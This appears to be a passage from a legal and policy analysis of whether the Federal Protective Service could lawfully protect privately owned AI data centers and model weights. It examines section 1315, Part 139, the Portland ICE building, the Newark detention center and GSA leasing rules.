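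DHS made a similar argument about percentages in 2024, when its inspector general criticized its oversight of guards. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024), the department objected that the deficient visits to guard posts in the audit were less than 1 percent of all the visits FPS had made. This fairly answers a claim that the whole program is failing, but it is less reassuring for a building where one successful theft could do lasting harm, because a capable thief would look for the hour when the post was empty.

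### How far Portland stretched FPS

When guards need help from someone with police powers, FPS has to send one of its officers. A lawsuit over the National Guard produced unusually detailed evidence of how many officers FPS can spare. From June 2025, protesters gathered regularly outside the Lindquist Federal Building, an ICE facility in Portland, Oregon. Many of the protests were peaceful, but some were not. On 14 June, according to an FPS declaration in the case, protesters put chains on the exterior doors and broke the glass in the front door while officers barricaded themselves inside. Tactical teams from the Border Patrol and ICE eventually pushed the crowd back to the street. The building closed for more than three weeks.

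In September the administration ordered 200 members of the Oregon National Guard into federal service to protect the site, and the state and city sued. The government argued in part that FPS could not cope. In October a Ninth Circuit appeals panel accepted this in *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), relying on a sworn statement by Robert Cantu, a senior FPS official. Cantu said that 115 officers from other regions had deployed to Portland, that 12-hour shifts seven days a week had become normal, and that the response had cost over $2 million in overtime and expenses. The judges described the 115 as nearly a quarter of FPS officers nationwide.

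That figure was wrong. On 27 October the Department of Justice (2025) told the court that 115 was the number of deployments, made by 86 officers, some of whom had gone more than once. Of those officers, 65 were inspectors, who patrol federal buildings and respond to incidents there. They made up about 13.1 percent of all FPS inspectors. The government had compared deployments of all kinds of officers with the number of inspectors alone, which made the share look almost twice as large as it was. The plaintiffs also complained that the figure implied 115 officers were in Portland at once, but the department replied that it had never claimed this.

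Cantu (2025) corrected his figure the next day in *Amended Declaration of Robert Cantu* but stood by his conclusion that FPS could not keep protecting the building around the clock without help. The Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's order the same day. The correction weakens the claim that Portland took up most of the agency's resources, though 13 percent of inspectors is still a lot for one building. DHS OIG (2021) had already found that FPS struggled in Portland during the 2020 protests.

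Portland also suggests that local police may not always fill the gap. FPS told the court that the city's police would respond only to "life/safety" situations at the ICE building, not to anything related to immigration. By FPS's account, they did not intervene even when a group of protesters was assaulting a woman outside. Police had made 25 arrests at the protests in June, however, and they would surely treat a gunman at an ordinary office as an emergency. Their response is harder to predict at a site at the center of a political dispute, and some data centers have drawn strong local opposition.

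### A site that needs armed help within minutes

The corrected Portland figures imply that FPS has about 500 inspectors. Filling one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or slightly more than four people working 40-hour weeks. If FPS spread its inspectors evenly over the week, about 120 would be on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 70 properties. More of them probably work during business hours, which would leave fewer on nights and weekends. Inspectors also have other work, including inspecting PSO posts. The Department of Homeland Security reported 58,084 of these inspections in fiscal year 2022, well over 100 for each inspector at current staffing.

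A site that needs an armed response within minutes therefore cannot count on FPS officers to arrive from elsewhere. It would need armed people on the premises and local police close enough to back them up. This matters more at remote sites. Amitay warned in 2013 that police could take a long time to reach some remote FPS-protected facilities, and many large data centers are outside cities.

PSOs could guard the premises if the site qualified for FPS protection, but a private company could hire guards from the same firms without involving FPS. In Virginia, those guards would keep arrest powers that they would lose on an FPS contract. FPS pays about $130,000 a year per guard on average, so keeping six guards on duty around the clock would cost about $3.3 million a year, which is small next to the cost of a large data center. The main advantages of PSOs would be that disobeying them is a federal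 misdemeanor and that they have a direct line to FPS dispatchers.

Stationing FPS officers at the site would put people with police powers at the door, but FPS doesn't have enough staff to do this at many sites. Keeping two officers on duty at all times would take at least eight or nine people per site, before allowing for leave and training. Ten sites would need about 84 officers, nearly as many as FPS sent to Portland over the whole summer, and FPS would have to keep them at the sites permanently.

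## Which property counts as owned, occupied or secured by the federal government

Subsection (a) of section 1315 sets the outer limit on where FPS may send officers or guards. "To the extent provided for by transfers" under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the Secretary must protect buildings, grounds and property that the federal government, including its agencies, instrumentalities and corporations, owns, occupies or secures. Most of these terms have a narrow and a broad reading, and a privately owned data center would usually be covered only under the broad one.

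### The opening limit on transfers

On the narrow reading, the Secretary's duty covers the same buildings that GSA's police could protect before the 2002 Act. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the Act moved FPS to DHS along with the GSA Administrator's functions relating to it. GSA's police could protect a building only if the government owned or occupied it and GSA had charge and control of it, and GSA could not transfer more authority than it had. The word "secured" would not add any buildings, because securing a building had never been enough to give GSA's police authority over it.

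Even this reading covers more than GSA's own buildings. The old law let GSA lend its police, on request, to another federal department to protect government property under that department's control. The Secretary would have inherited that arrangement too.

DHS takes a broader view. In the proposed version of Part 139, it wrote that Congress had expanded the mission beyond GSA property and that the statute does not distinguish between GSA and non-GSA federal property. FPS already protects some buildings that belong to DHS and to the Department of Health and Human Services. GSA seems to agree with DHS. Its January 2026 Federal Register notice described its old conduct rules as covering less than DHS's authority under section 1315.

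The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) probably has the stronger argument here. Congress dropped the "charge and control" condition in the same Act that made the transfers, which would be odd if it wanted the condition to survive. The Act also moved other agencies into DHS, including the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration, so "transfers" may cover more than the one from GSA. Still, DHS left out the opening limit when it quoted subsection (a) in the final rule, and it did not explain what the limit does.

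The opening words of subsection (a) probably limit the Secretary's duty, because DHS does not treat the subsection as covering every federal building. The Department of Veterans Affairs has its own authority to keep order on its property, and DHS said it would not impose Part 139 on agencies that do not get their security and law enforcement services from DHS. Without the opening words, "shall protect" would seem to oblige the Secretary to guard all of those agencies' buildings. The words may confine the duty to the kinds of protective work that came to DHS in 2002. GSA's police were never responsible for guarding private buildings with no federal owner or occupant, so the GSA transfer alone gives the Secretary no duty to guard an ordinary data center.

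### Owned and occupied

The government owns a building when it holds title to it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "Federal property" to include vehicles, equipment and "any movable article" that the government owns, occupies or secures, as long as it is also under the Secretary's protection. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *New DHS Rules Affecting Protests Near Federal Property* (2025) notes that this definition is broader than GSA's old rules. It warns that officers could use Part 139 far from any federal building, for example against someone whose conduct affects a person inside a DHS vehicle.

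The same definition could cover a server that a federal agency owns and keeps in a private data center. Smashing the server might then violate Part 139, but the building around it would still be private property.

Whether section 1315 supports even that much is debatable. Congress referred to "persons on the property" and required DHS to post its regulations in a conspicuous place there, which suggests that it meant places rather than equipment. But it also listed "property" separately after "buildings" and "grounds", and the word is ordinarily broad enough to include equipment. The answer matters little at a data center, because destroying a federal server is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1361 either way.

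Model weights would be federal property only if a contract gave the government title to them. An agency that pays to use a model normally gets a license, and the developer keeps the weights.

Congress did not define "occupied" either. In ordinary use, it means taking up space. An agency that sends questions to a model over the internet uses the company's computers but does not occupy the building they are in. An agency that rents a suite does occupy space, though how much of the building counts as occupied depends on the form of tenancy, which the next section covers.

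### Whether "secured" carries police powers

The word "secured" appears only once in section 1315. Wherever else Congress said which property it meant, it used a shorter phrase.

| Clause | What it does | Property it covers |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Gives the Secretary the duty to protect | Owned, occupied or secured |
| (b)(1) | Lets the Secretary designate officers | Owned or occupied |
| (b)(2)(E) | Lets officers investigate offenses | Owned or occupied |
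| (c)(1) | Lets the Secretary make regulations | Owned or occupied |
| (d)(1) | Lets the Secretary lend officers to an agency | Owned or occupied, and in that agency's charge or control |
| (e) | Lets the Secretary make agreements with other governments | Owned or occupied |

DHS uses "secured" throughout Part 139 but does not define it there. In a law about protecting buildings, the most natural meaning is "guarded". "Obtained", as in securing an office, is possible but would add little to "owned" and "occupied". The word can also describe a loan backed by a mortgage, but that meaning would make the Secretary responsible for private homes on which a federal agency had lent money, so Congress almost certainly did not mean it.

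That meaning can make the law circular. Suppose an AI company asked for help and the Secretary posted two FPS officers at its gate. The government would then be securing the building, so the Secretary would have a duty to protect it, and that duty would justify posting the officers. The Secretary could bring any building in the country under federal protection by sending someone to guard it, so it would hardly matter whether the government owned or occupied anything there.

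A more sensible reading avoids the circle by requiring that some other law first put the government in charge of security. Airport checkpoints may be an example. Local governments own most large American airports, but TSA, which came to DHS under the same Act, has a statutory duty to screen passengers. A building that federal agents have seized under a court order might be another. On this reading, a private data center would count as secured only if a separate statute or a court order had made the government responsible for its security. A later section covers whether an official's declaration could do the same.

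Even at a building that counts as secured, it is doubtful that officers could use their police powers. The best argument that they could is that Congress told the Secretary to protect these places, and protection may do little good if nobody there can make an arrest. DHS seems to accept this, because its definition of federal property includes secured property, and a person who breaks the rules there can go to jail. The omission of secured property from the police powers could also be a drafting accident. The law before 2002 already used the phrase "owned or occupied", so the drafters may have copied it into the new text without noticing that subsection (a) now covered secured property too.

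The objections look stronger. Congress replaced the whole section in 2002 and used the shorter phrase five times. One of those uses is in subsection (e), on agreements with state and local governments, which had no equivalent in the old law to copy. Courts generally presume that Congress acts deliberately when it uses a word in one part of a law and leaves it out of another, as the Supreme Court said in *Russello v. United States* (1983).

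The duty to protect would still have effect without police powers, because the Secretary could use contract guards, cameras and security advice, or get help from local police who agreed to provide it. The clause on using other police forces does not mention owned or occupied property. The section's title refers to "public property", and courts sometimes consult a title when the text is unclear. Because violating Part 139 can lead to prison, a court still in real doubt should favor the defendant.

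No court appears to have settled the question. The better reading of the text is that "secured" adds to the property the Secretary must protect but not to the places where officers have police powers. A company whose data center counted as "secured" might receive guards and advice, but it would still have to call the local police or the FBI for an arrest.

It is also unclear who would pay for them, since FPS depends on fees from federal agencies and Part 139 does not mention charging a private company.

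### Government corporations and federal shareholdings

Subsection (a) also covers property of any "wholly owned or mixed-ownership corporation" of the federal government. The law on government corporations lists the mixed-ownership corporations by name in 31 U.S.C. 9101, so a company is not one merely because the government holds some of its shares. The list includes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Home Loan Banks, several farm lending banks, and bodies that Congress set up to deal with the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Congress removed Amtrak from the list in 1997.

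Section 1315 does not refer to this list, so a court could in theory go beyond it. But the list is good evidence of what Congress means by the phrase, and whether a body is on it depends little on who owns its shares. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has no shareholders, and private financial institutions own the stock of the Federal Home Loan Banks. These bodies are alike in operating under federal laws written for them and serving a public purpose.

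In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for just under 10 percent of its stock. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel's ownership is now literally mixed, so a government lawyer could argue that its factories and data centers come under subsection (a).

The argument would probably fail. Intel is not on the list, and Congress referred to corporations "thereof", meaning corporations of the federal government, which is an odd description of a company that is about 90 percent privately owned. The government's shares also do not make it the owner of Intel's buildings. In *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court applied the ordinary rule that a corporation's property belongs to the corporation, not its shareholders.

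It would be no easier to call Intel a federal "instrumentality", another term in subsection (a). In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court decided that Amtrak was part of the government for purposes of constitutional rights because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue government goals and the government had permanently kept the power to appoint most of its directors. None of this is true of Intel. The case was not about building security, but a court would probably look for similar signs of control.

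The literal reading would also have the strange result of requiring the Secretary to protect all of Intel's sites, including its factories in Ireland and Israel. The Treasury owned about 61 percent of the new General Motors after the 2009 bankruptcy, but there is no sign that FPS began guarding the company's plants.

A federal minority stake in an AI developer would therefore not bring the developer's data centers under section 1315. The section could apply if Congress created a company to run data centers and let the President appoint most of its board.

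### What Part 139 counts as a federal facility

A building can meet Part 139's own definition of "Federal facility" in two ways. One is that the government owns or leases all or part of the building, and federal employees or contractors' workers regularly occupy it for nonmilitary activities.

The second, which is more relevant to private companies, covers a building, or part of one, that a contractor buys or leases "solely" to carry out nonmilitary federal work under an agency's direction. The property can qualify even if the government has no lease and no federal employee works there.

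"Solely" is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A contractor that acquires a building to serve both an agency and commercial customers does not qualify, even if the agency pays for most of it. Whether a building qualifies also seems to depend on why the contractor acquired it. A company that built a data center for business customers and later turned it over to a single agency would have trouble showing that it acquired the building for federal work. The agency must also direct the mission, which suggests that it must do more than buy a service.

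However, a contractor's building could be a federal facility and still be outside Part 139, which applies to "Federal property", a term defined separately. Federal property is property that the government owns, occupies or secures and that is under the Secretary's protection.

DHS also seems to have written the rules with federal tenants in mind. The committee of federal tenants, or the senior official of the only agency in the building, is responsible for having the required notice posted and for deciding whether visitors are screened. In a contractor's building with no federal tenant, nobody would have those responsibilities.

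Section 1315 does not mention buildings that contractors acquire, although DHS said in the proposed rule that it had derived its definition of a federal facility from that section. DHS's wording matches a definition that the executive branch already used for its building security standards. The government can reasonably tell its agencies that a contractor's building should have proper locks and cameras, but it needs authority from Congress to create criminal offenses for the public. Subsection (c)(1) gives that authority only for property that the government owns or occupies.

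DHS cannot widen that authority by writing a broader definition. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts must decide for themselves what an unclear law means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Someone charged with trespassing in a contractor's building could therefore argue that the government neither owned nor occupied it, and that DHS had no power to apply Part 139 there.

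DHS's best reply would be that the government can occupy a building through its contractor. If the contractor's workers there do only an agency's work, under the agency's direction, they are in much the same position as the agency's own staff. This would also explain why "solely" is in the definition. The argument has some force for a building used only for federal work, but is much weaker when the contractor also uses the building for its own business.

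DHS cited *United States v. Parker*, a 2014 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a Forest Service rule against conduct that affects property the service administers. The decision supports DHS's position on conduct outside the property line, but it doesn't help determine which buildings are federal.

Protesters have challenged Part 139 on other grounds. In December 2025, Judge Ann Aiken blocked its ban on "unusual noise" for 14 days on the sidewalks around a federal building in Eugene, Oregon, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS adopts regulation governing the protection of federal property* (2025). She found that the ban was probably too vague, too broad or both. A defendant could make a similar argument about a private building with nothing on the outside to show that federal rules apply.

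### A private detention center in Newark

Privately owned immigration detention centers are probably the closest existing parallel to an AI company's building used for federal work. ICE uses more than 200 detention facilities but owns only a few, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security’s Authority to Determine Detention Locations*. Private companies or state and local governments own most of the others. The prison company GEO Group owns one of the best-known centers, the 1,000-bed Delaney Hall in Newark, New Jersey.

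On 9 May 2025, federal agents arrested Newark's mayor, Ras Baraka, for trespassing at a facility owned by GEO, a private company. To bring a federal charge, the government had to explain why the building was federal territory. The criminal complaint, quoted in Marcy Wheeler's emptywheel post *LaMonica McIver and Schrödinger's Baraka*, stated that because of GEO's contract with ICE, the facility "has been acquired for the use of the United States" and was under federal jurisdiction.

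This wording resembles the definition of special territorial jurisdiction in 18 U.S.C. 7(3), which the Justice Department's *Territorial Jurisdiction* reproduces. The part of the definition that the complaint echoes covers land only if the United States has acquired it for federal use and has exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction over it. The quoted passage does not claim either kind of jurisdiction. A contract for detention services would not normally take away the state's primary authority over a building.

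Bloomberg Law's *Newark Mayor Baraka Could Face July Trial in Trespassing Case* (2025) reported that Baraka's lawyers planned to argue that the agents had no jurisdiction to arrest him. The court did not have to decide that question because prosecutors dropped the case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Baraka* lists an order of dismissal dated 21 May, less than two weeks after the arrest.

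The case also had a problem that could arise at any privately owned site. According to Wheeler, the government later conceded that a GEO guard had let Baraka through the gate. Trespassing is harder to prove when the owner's guard admits someone whom federal agents want to keep out.

Part 139 was not yet in force at the time. If a similar arrest happened today, prosecutors could try to use it, and they would have a reasonable argument under section 1315 itself that does not depend on the word "secured". If ICE staff regularly work at Delaney Hall, the government arguably occupies at least the parts they use. It might occupy the whole building, since the detainees are in federal custody.

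The contractor route would be less certain. GEO acquired Delaney Hall in 2017 when it bought another corrections company, and the building has also served as a halfway house. GEO therefore did not acquire it solely for a federal mission, even if it now uses the building only for that purpose.

The dispute over the building's status resumed during protests in the spring of 2026. Police and federal officers had arrested more than 80 people there by early June, according to ABC News' *What to know about the ongoing protests and arrests* (2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a Justice Department statement that federal officers were protecting "United States' property and facilities". But when Baraka scaled back the city's police presence, he said he was reluctant to keep spending tax dollars to guard a privately owned facility, according to PBS's *What to know about the protests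 and arrests*.

The arrests do not show who was right. For example, prosecutors charged one protester after he allegedly bit an ICE officer, but assaulting an on-duty federal officer is a crime anywhere, so they did not need to prove the building was federal property.

Courts have usually treated such buildings as private when states and cities try to regulate them. *State and Local Property Law Responses to Federal Actions* (Godar, 2026) describes a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit let Washington State require sanitary and safe conditions at a detention center that GEO runs. In February 2026, a Kansas appeals court let the city of Leavenworth apply its zoning laws to the prison company CoreCivic, which wanted to reopen a detention center there. But federal appeals courts struck down state bans on private detention centers because the bans would have controlled how the federal government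 does its work.

These cases are about state power and don't interpret section 1315, but they suggest that a federal contract alone doesn't give a private building the same legal status as one the government owns. Federal ownership would remove most of the doubt. Godar reports that DHS acquired at least 10 warehouse sites for detention in early 2026, and any it bought outright are plainly "owned".

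### An AI developer with many customers

A typical AI developer has a much weaker claim than GEO. It sells access to its models to businesses, individual users and perhaps several federal agencies, often from the same data centers, and it usually trains new models there for its own purposes. The table applies the rules to a few possible arrangements in which the developer owns the building or leases it from another company, and no federal employees work there.

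| Arrangement | Contractor route in Part 139 | Does the government own or occupy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer serves agencies and commercial customers from the same halls | No, because federal work is not the sole purpose | No |
| The developer leases one hall solely to run a system for a civilian agency, under its direction | Possibly, for that hall | Arguably, if the contractor's staff count as the agency's presence |
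| The developer leases the same kind of hall for a military mission | No, because the mission is military | Arguably, on the same theory, since section 1315 does not exclude military work |
| The developer turns an existing commercial data center over to one civilian agency | Doubtful, because it acquired the building for another purpose | Arguably, on the same theory |

Whether a property counts as owned, occupied or secured by the federal government does not depend on how important the developer is to national security. A small records office that a contractor leased solely for one civilian agency might qualify, but a data center that also served the public would not, even if it held the world's most capable model.

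The dedicated hall in the second row is the developer's best chance of federal protection, but it would do little to protect a widely used model from theft, because federal protection would cover at most the copy of the weights inside the hall. A developer that also offers the model to the public needs other copies in its commercial data centers, and a thief could steal one of those instead.

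## Leasing: when the government is a tenant in a private facility

A privately owned building ordinarily comes under FPS protection because a federal agency rents it. The landlord still owns the building, and section 1315 covers the space the government occupies for as long as the government stays. An AI company could therefore get some federal protection for a data center by renting part of it to an agency. The extent of that protection would depend on which rooms the agency rented and how it used them.

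### How GSA takes a lease

GSA does most of the leasing for civilian agencies. Under 40 U.S.C. 585 (*Lease agreements*), it may rent space from a private owner "for the accommodation of a federal agency". The building may already exist, or the owner may be constructing it for the agency. GSA assigns the space to an agency and can later reassign it to a different one.

A lease can bind the government for at most 20 years. GSA has to commit only the rent due in the current fiscal year, so it can sign a long lease without first getting the full term's rent from Congress. GSA's *Authority to lease*, a section of its acquisition manual, requires the lease to be signed by a GSA contracting officer acting within a written appointment. A cabinet secretary's promise of a federal tenant to an AI company would therefore not bind GSA.

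Some agencies can lease space on their own authority, but they have to arrange FPS protection separately by requesting officers under subsection (d) of section 1315 and paying FPS's fees.

Large leases also need approval from Congress. Under 40 U.S.C. 3307, GSA sends a prospectus describing the project and its cost to one committee in each house, and Congress may not appropriate the rent until both committees approve. The requirement originally applied to leases with an average rent above $1.5 million a year, but GSA may adjust that threshold for construction costs, and it is now above $3 million. Three megawatts of data center space would exceed it, costing about $6.5 million a year at a market rate of roughly $180 a month per kilowatt. The largest AI campuses use hundreds of megawatts. An agency could rent an office or a small server room on such a campus without committee approval, but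 not a large training hall.

### Who decides on guards and who pays for them

Most of the properties FPS protects have no guards (PSOs), and a lease does not automatically provide them. A building's protection depends largely on its facility security level, which runs from I (lowest) to V. The tenants set the level with their security organization, using the Interagency Security Committee's standard. They consider how critical the agency's mission is, how symbolic the building is, how many people work there, how big it is, and what threats the tenants face.

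Data halls would score low on some of these factors because very few people work in them. An agency that wanted a high security level for a hall would have to argue that its mission there was critical or that the threat was serious.

In its template for small leases, GSA (2025) instructs staff not to contact FPS about spaces of 10,000 square feet or less and to use Level I, the lowest security level, unless the agency asks for a higher one. If it does, GSA staff are supposed to check with FPS that the higher level is appropriate. An agency that rented a single office in a data center would therefore probably get little attention from FPS unless it asked for it.

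In a building with several federal tenants, each agency's vote on the Facility Security Committee is weighted by how much space it rents. If the building has only one federal tenant, the developer would have to persuade that agency's senior official in the building to buy guards out of the agency's budget.

The agency would pay FPS three kinds of fee, which FEDweek lists as basic, building-specific and agency-specific. The basic fee brings in about a quarter of FPS's budget and pays for general services such as dispatch and security assessments. The building-specific fee covers measures the tenants share, such as guards at the main entrance, and the agency-specific fee covers extras one tenant orders for its own space.

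Section 586(c), the law behind these fees, is in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title. It allows an executive agency to charge for "space and services" at rates GSA approves. It doesn't specify whom the agency may charge, so it doesn't forbid charging a private company. DHS's own rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assessments for protective services* (2025), relies on section 586(c) but authorizes charges only to federal agencies under the Secretary's protection.

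DHS could try to rewrite that rule to include private payers. This would not help a company whose building is not covered by section 1315, because authority to charge for a service does not give an agency authority to provide it. A company whose building is already covered could more simply charge its federal tenant less rent and let that tenant spend the savings on guards.

### The Portland immigration building

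The ICE building in Portland, Oregon, where protests drew many FPS officers in 2025, is private property. Zielinski (2026), a reporter for Oregon Public Broadcasting, identifies the owner as Stuart Lindquist. GSA's *Lease Amendment No. 9* (2013) also lists Lindquist, doing business as Lindquist Homes, as the landlord and the United States as the tenant. The Ninth Circuit judges called it the "Lindquist Federal Building", a name that could mislead readers into thinking the government owns it.

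GSA's award notice, *Lease of office space in Portland, Oregon* (2010), dates the lease to 21 April 2010 and values it at about $44 million. The original term was 15 years with an option to renew. GSA used *Supplemental Agreement No. 1* to exercise the option early, which brought the term to 20 years, the maximum under section 585. The agreement also made the government responsible for all of the building's property tax when the tax changes, which is consistent with the government being the only tenant.

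The government rents 54,618 square feet on four floors, plus 102 secured parking spaces, for "such purposes as determined by" GSA. The base rent started at about $2.14 million a year and is now about $2.36 million. The term runs from 27 September 2013 to 26 September 2033. It began almost three and a half years after the award, and GSA had no usable space until then. An AI company that wanted federal protection for a model it was already training could not wait that long, though an agency could move into a finished office much faster.

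Much of the work on the building was specific to immigration enforcement. GSA's *Lease Amendment No. 10* (2013) lists government-ordered changes, including alterations to the garage for the agency's vehicles, security systems, and custom hooks for detainee storage. It also raised the cap on improvement costs to just over $7 million. These changes suggest that the agency rented the building for its enforcement work, not to obtain guards.

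The 2013 papers complicate the idea that leasing space is the same as occupying it. When the term began, 14,865 of the 54,618 square feet, or about 27 percent, stood empty. The government still paid about $488,000 a year for that part, after a small vacancy deduction. The amendment describes the space as "not being occupied". Section 1315 may use "occupied" more broadly, since a tenant with the exclusive right to use a room arguably occupies it. The distinction hardly matters in Portland, because the empty space was in a complex the government otherwise used. It would matter more if an agency leased a data center hall and left it unused.

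The government relies on section 1315 to protect the building. In its February 2026 brief, the Department of Justice quoted the duty in subsection (a), wrote that it "includes the Portland ICE facility", and added that the job falls mainly to FPS. The department did not specify whether the building counts as "owned", "occupied" or "secured", but "occupied" fits a building that the government rents and ICE uses every day.

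A federal judge has since described FPS's role in the same way. In *Opinion & Order*, a ruling on a lawsuit by neighbors over tear gas, Baggio (2026) wrote that ICE operates the building and that FPS is responsible for protecting it. She ruled for the neighbors but said the agencies "unquestionably have the power" to protect federal employees and property. She was not deciding whether section 1315 covers a leased building, and the passage rests partly on an FPS official's sworn statement, so it is better evidence of how everyone treats the building than of how a court would rule if someone contested the point.

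The City of Portland is pursuing Lindquist, as the site's owner, over how ICE uses it. According to the city's *Land use violation at the ICE facility*, the 2011 approval for the site does not allow ICE to keep detainees overnight or for more than 12 hours. The city found 25 violations in federal records covering ten months. A city hearings officer upheld the violation notice in July 2026, but a county court has put enforcement on hold. A developer that rented to an agency could likewise have to answer to the city for something its tenant did.

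### Five arrangements at one data center

Portland is an easy case because the government rents the whole building and fills most of it with its own staff. An AI developer would more likely offer an agency something smaller. Suppose a developer owns a campus with several server halls, trains its models there, and stores the weights on site. The table lists five ways a civilian agency could become involved, from least to most involvement.

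| Arrangement | Does the government occupy anything? | What FPS could protect | Are the developer's own halls and weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency buys cloud service | No | Nothing | No |
| The agency rents racks for its own servers | Doubtful, and at most the cage around the racks | The agency's servers, and perhaps the cage and the people in it | No |
| The agency leases a locked hall | Yes, the hall | The hall and the people in it | Only a copy of the weights inside the hall |
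| GSA leases a whole building and the developer runs it | Yes if an agency uses the building, doubtful if only the developer does | Possibly the whole building | Yes for that building, if the lease is lawful |
| A contractor acquires a building solely to do one agency's work | Arguably, through the contractor | Possibly the whole building | Only the copy used for that work |

Data center companies usually rent rack space under a service contract or a license rather than a lease. The customer may install and visit its machines, but the company controls the room and its staff can enter, so it is hard to call the customer an occupant. An agency would have a stronger case for occupying a locked cage if it held the only keys, because it could at least keep other people out. Even if the agency's own servers counted as federal property, a rack across the aisle that held the developer's weights would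 not.

When the government leases a locked hall in a private facility, it clearly occupies some space there. For example, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the federal retirement system, processes retirement papers in a former limestone mine in Boyers, Pennsylvania. The storage company Iron Mountain owns the mine and also runs a commercial data center there. OPM's employees occupy their part of the mine in the ordinary sense of the word, but that doesn't mean the government occupies the vaults and server rooms that Iron Mountain rents to other customers.

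Halls on one campus often share power, cooling and fiber-optic lines. If the agency's hall depended on the same generators as the developer's, sabotaging them would threaten federal property, and FPS would have a reason to investigate. The developer would benefit from federal policing meant to protect its tenant. But this would help only against attacks on the shared equipment, not against someone copying model weights in the developer's own hall.

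The developer could ask to keep its weights in the agency's hall. This makes sense if the agency is running that model for its own work. If the weights were there only for safekeeping, GSA would be paying for the developer's storage, and the agency would control physical access to the developer's most valuable asset.

**Leasing a whole building** fits the leasing law worst, although it looks the most attractive because everything inside would be on property the government rents. Section 585 allows GSA to assign leased space "to a federal agency", and the developer is not one. GSA may sublease, but only after deciding that the unexpired part of a lease is surplus, meaning that the government no longer needs it. GSA could not sensibly lease a building because an agency needed it, then immediately declare the lease surplus so that the developer could have the building back.

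The arrangement could work if the agency itself needed the computing and hired the developer to run the machines. The developer's staff would then be there as federal contractors. If they also used the building for ordinary commercial training, that would weaken the claim that the lease was for the agency. For a large AI site, the two congressional committees would also see the terms.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) comes close to having private buildings used solely for its work. A contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, supplies and operates the two supercomputers, in Manassas, Virginia, and Phoenix, Arizona, that run NOAA's main weather forecasts. If the contractor acquired the halls that house them only for NOAA's work, and NOAA directs that work, the halls might meet the contractor half of the "Federal facility" definition in Part 139, subject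 to the doubts about that definition in the previous section. An AI developer could build a similar site for an agency, but that would not bring the developer's own training halls elsewhere on the campus under the definition.

### How the federal firearms law draws the line

Congress used a different test in 18 U.S.C. 930, the law against bringing guns and other dangerous weapons into federal facilities. It defines a federal facility as a building, or part of one, that the federal government owns or leases and where federal employees are regularly present to do their jobs. Both conditions are easier to check than whether the government "occupies" a building, because a prosecutor can produce the lease and a staff list.

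Section 930, the firearms law, treats some of the five arrangements differently from Part 139. A leased hall used only by contractors' workers can qualify under Part 139 but not under section 930, because contractors are not federal employees. Section 930 would therefore not cover a hall that the agency rented but ran remotely, with a technician from the data center company replacing failed drives. It also would not cover a building that a contractor acquired in its own name, since the government would neither own nor lease it. A leased hall where the agency's own staff worked every day would meet both definitions.

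The comparison also suggests that a lease alone may not satisfy section 1315. Congress evidently knows how to write "leased" when it wants a lease to be enough, but in section 1315 it wrote "occupied." A signed lease is good evidence that the government occupies a place, but one could dispute whether it occupies a leased hall that is empty.

If a hall becomes a federal facility under section 930, a guard employed by the developer who carries a gun into it may be committing a crime. The law has an exception for carrying a weapon for lawful purposes, but its scope is uncertain, so the developer and the agency would need to agree in writing on who may be armed inside and outside the hall. The agency would also have to post notices at the public entrances, because without them the government generally cannot convict someone of simple possession unless that person actually knew about the ban.

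### Whether a lease signed only to get guards would hold up

Suppose a developer and a sympathetic agency arrange a lease even though the agency has no real need for the space. The agency rents a small office beside the server halls, puts two employees in it and asks FPS for guards. A critic would have good grounds for calling the lease a sham.

Section 585, the leasing statute, requires lease terms to be "necessary for the accommodation of the federal agency". Two desks accommodate two employees, but nothing about the agency's work explains why those desks must be next to an AI company's servers. If the real reason for the lease is that the company wants police protection, GSA would be using its leasing power for a purpose Congress did not authorize.

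Appropriations law also limits what an agency can lease. Agencies may spend money only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it (31 U.S.C. 1301), and a year's money has to meet a genuine need of that year. Rent on a laboratory for testing AI models can be a proper expense for an agency whose job includes that testing, but rent and FPS fees are much harder to justify for a room leased to get protection for the landlord.

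The developer might offer the room for free to avoid the problem with the rent, but that would create two others. GSA's general authority to accept gifts of property covers only unconditional gifts, and a room that came with an understanding about guards would be conditional. Part 139 also defines a federal tenant as an agency that "occupies space and pays rent", so an agency with a free room would not clearly be a tenant under the rules FPS enforces.

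Competition rules also normally require GSA to invite offers from landlords and choose among them by stated criteria, as its standard template, *Request for Lease Proposals* (2025), provides. If the agency only needs an office in the area, other landlords can offer one, and a high-security data center campus is unlikely to be the cheapest. To name the developer's building in advance, GSA would have to explain in writing why no other building would do. A landlord who lost out could protest to GAO, which hears disputes over federal contracts and would examine the reasons for the choice.

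Even a developer that overcame these obstacles might not like the lease terms. A December 2020 law, printed in the notes to section 585 of the U.S. Code, governs leases of high-security space, meaning space for nonmilitary work at security level III or above. The owner and its property managers may not enter without the federal tenant's prior approval, which the tenant may grant only when access is clearly consistent with its own mission. These terms are sensible for a landlord who rents out offices, but they would be very awkward for a developer that kept its weights in the hall it rented to the government and needed its engineers to reach them at night. The law does require written procedures for emergencies.

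The developer would also lose some control over which agency occupies the leased space. GSA can reassign the space, and the Portland lease let GSA decide how the building was used. Unless the lease ruled it out, GSA could later replace a quiet research office with a more controversial agency. Federal tenants worry about their neighbors too. When GSA sought office space in Bend, Oregon, it excluded any building within 400 feet of an ICE office or a tax office, among others.

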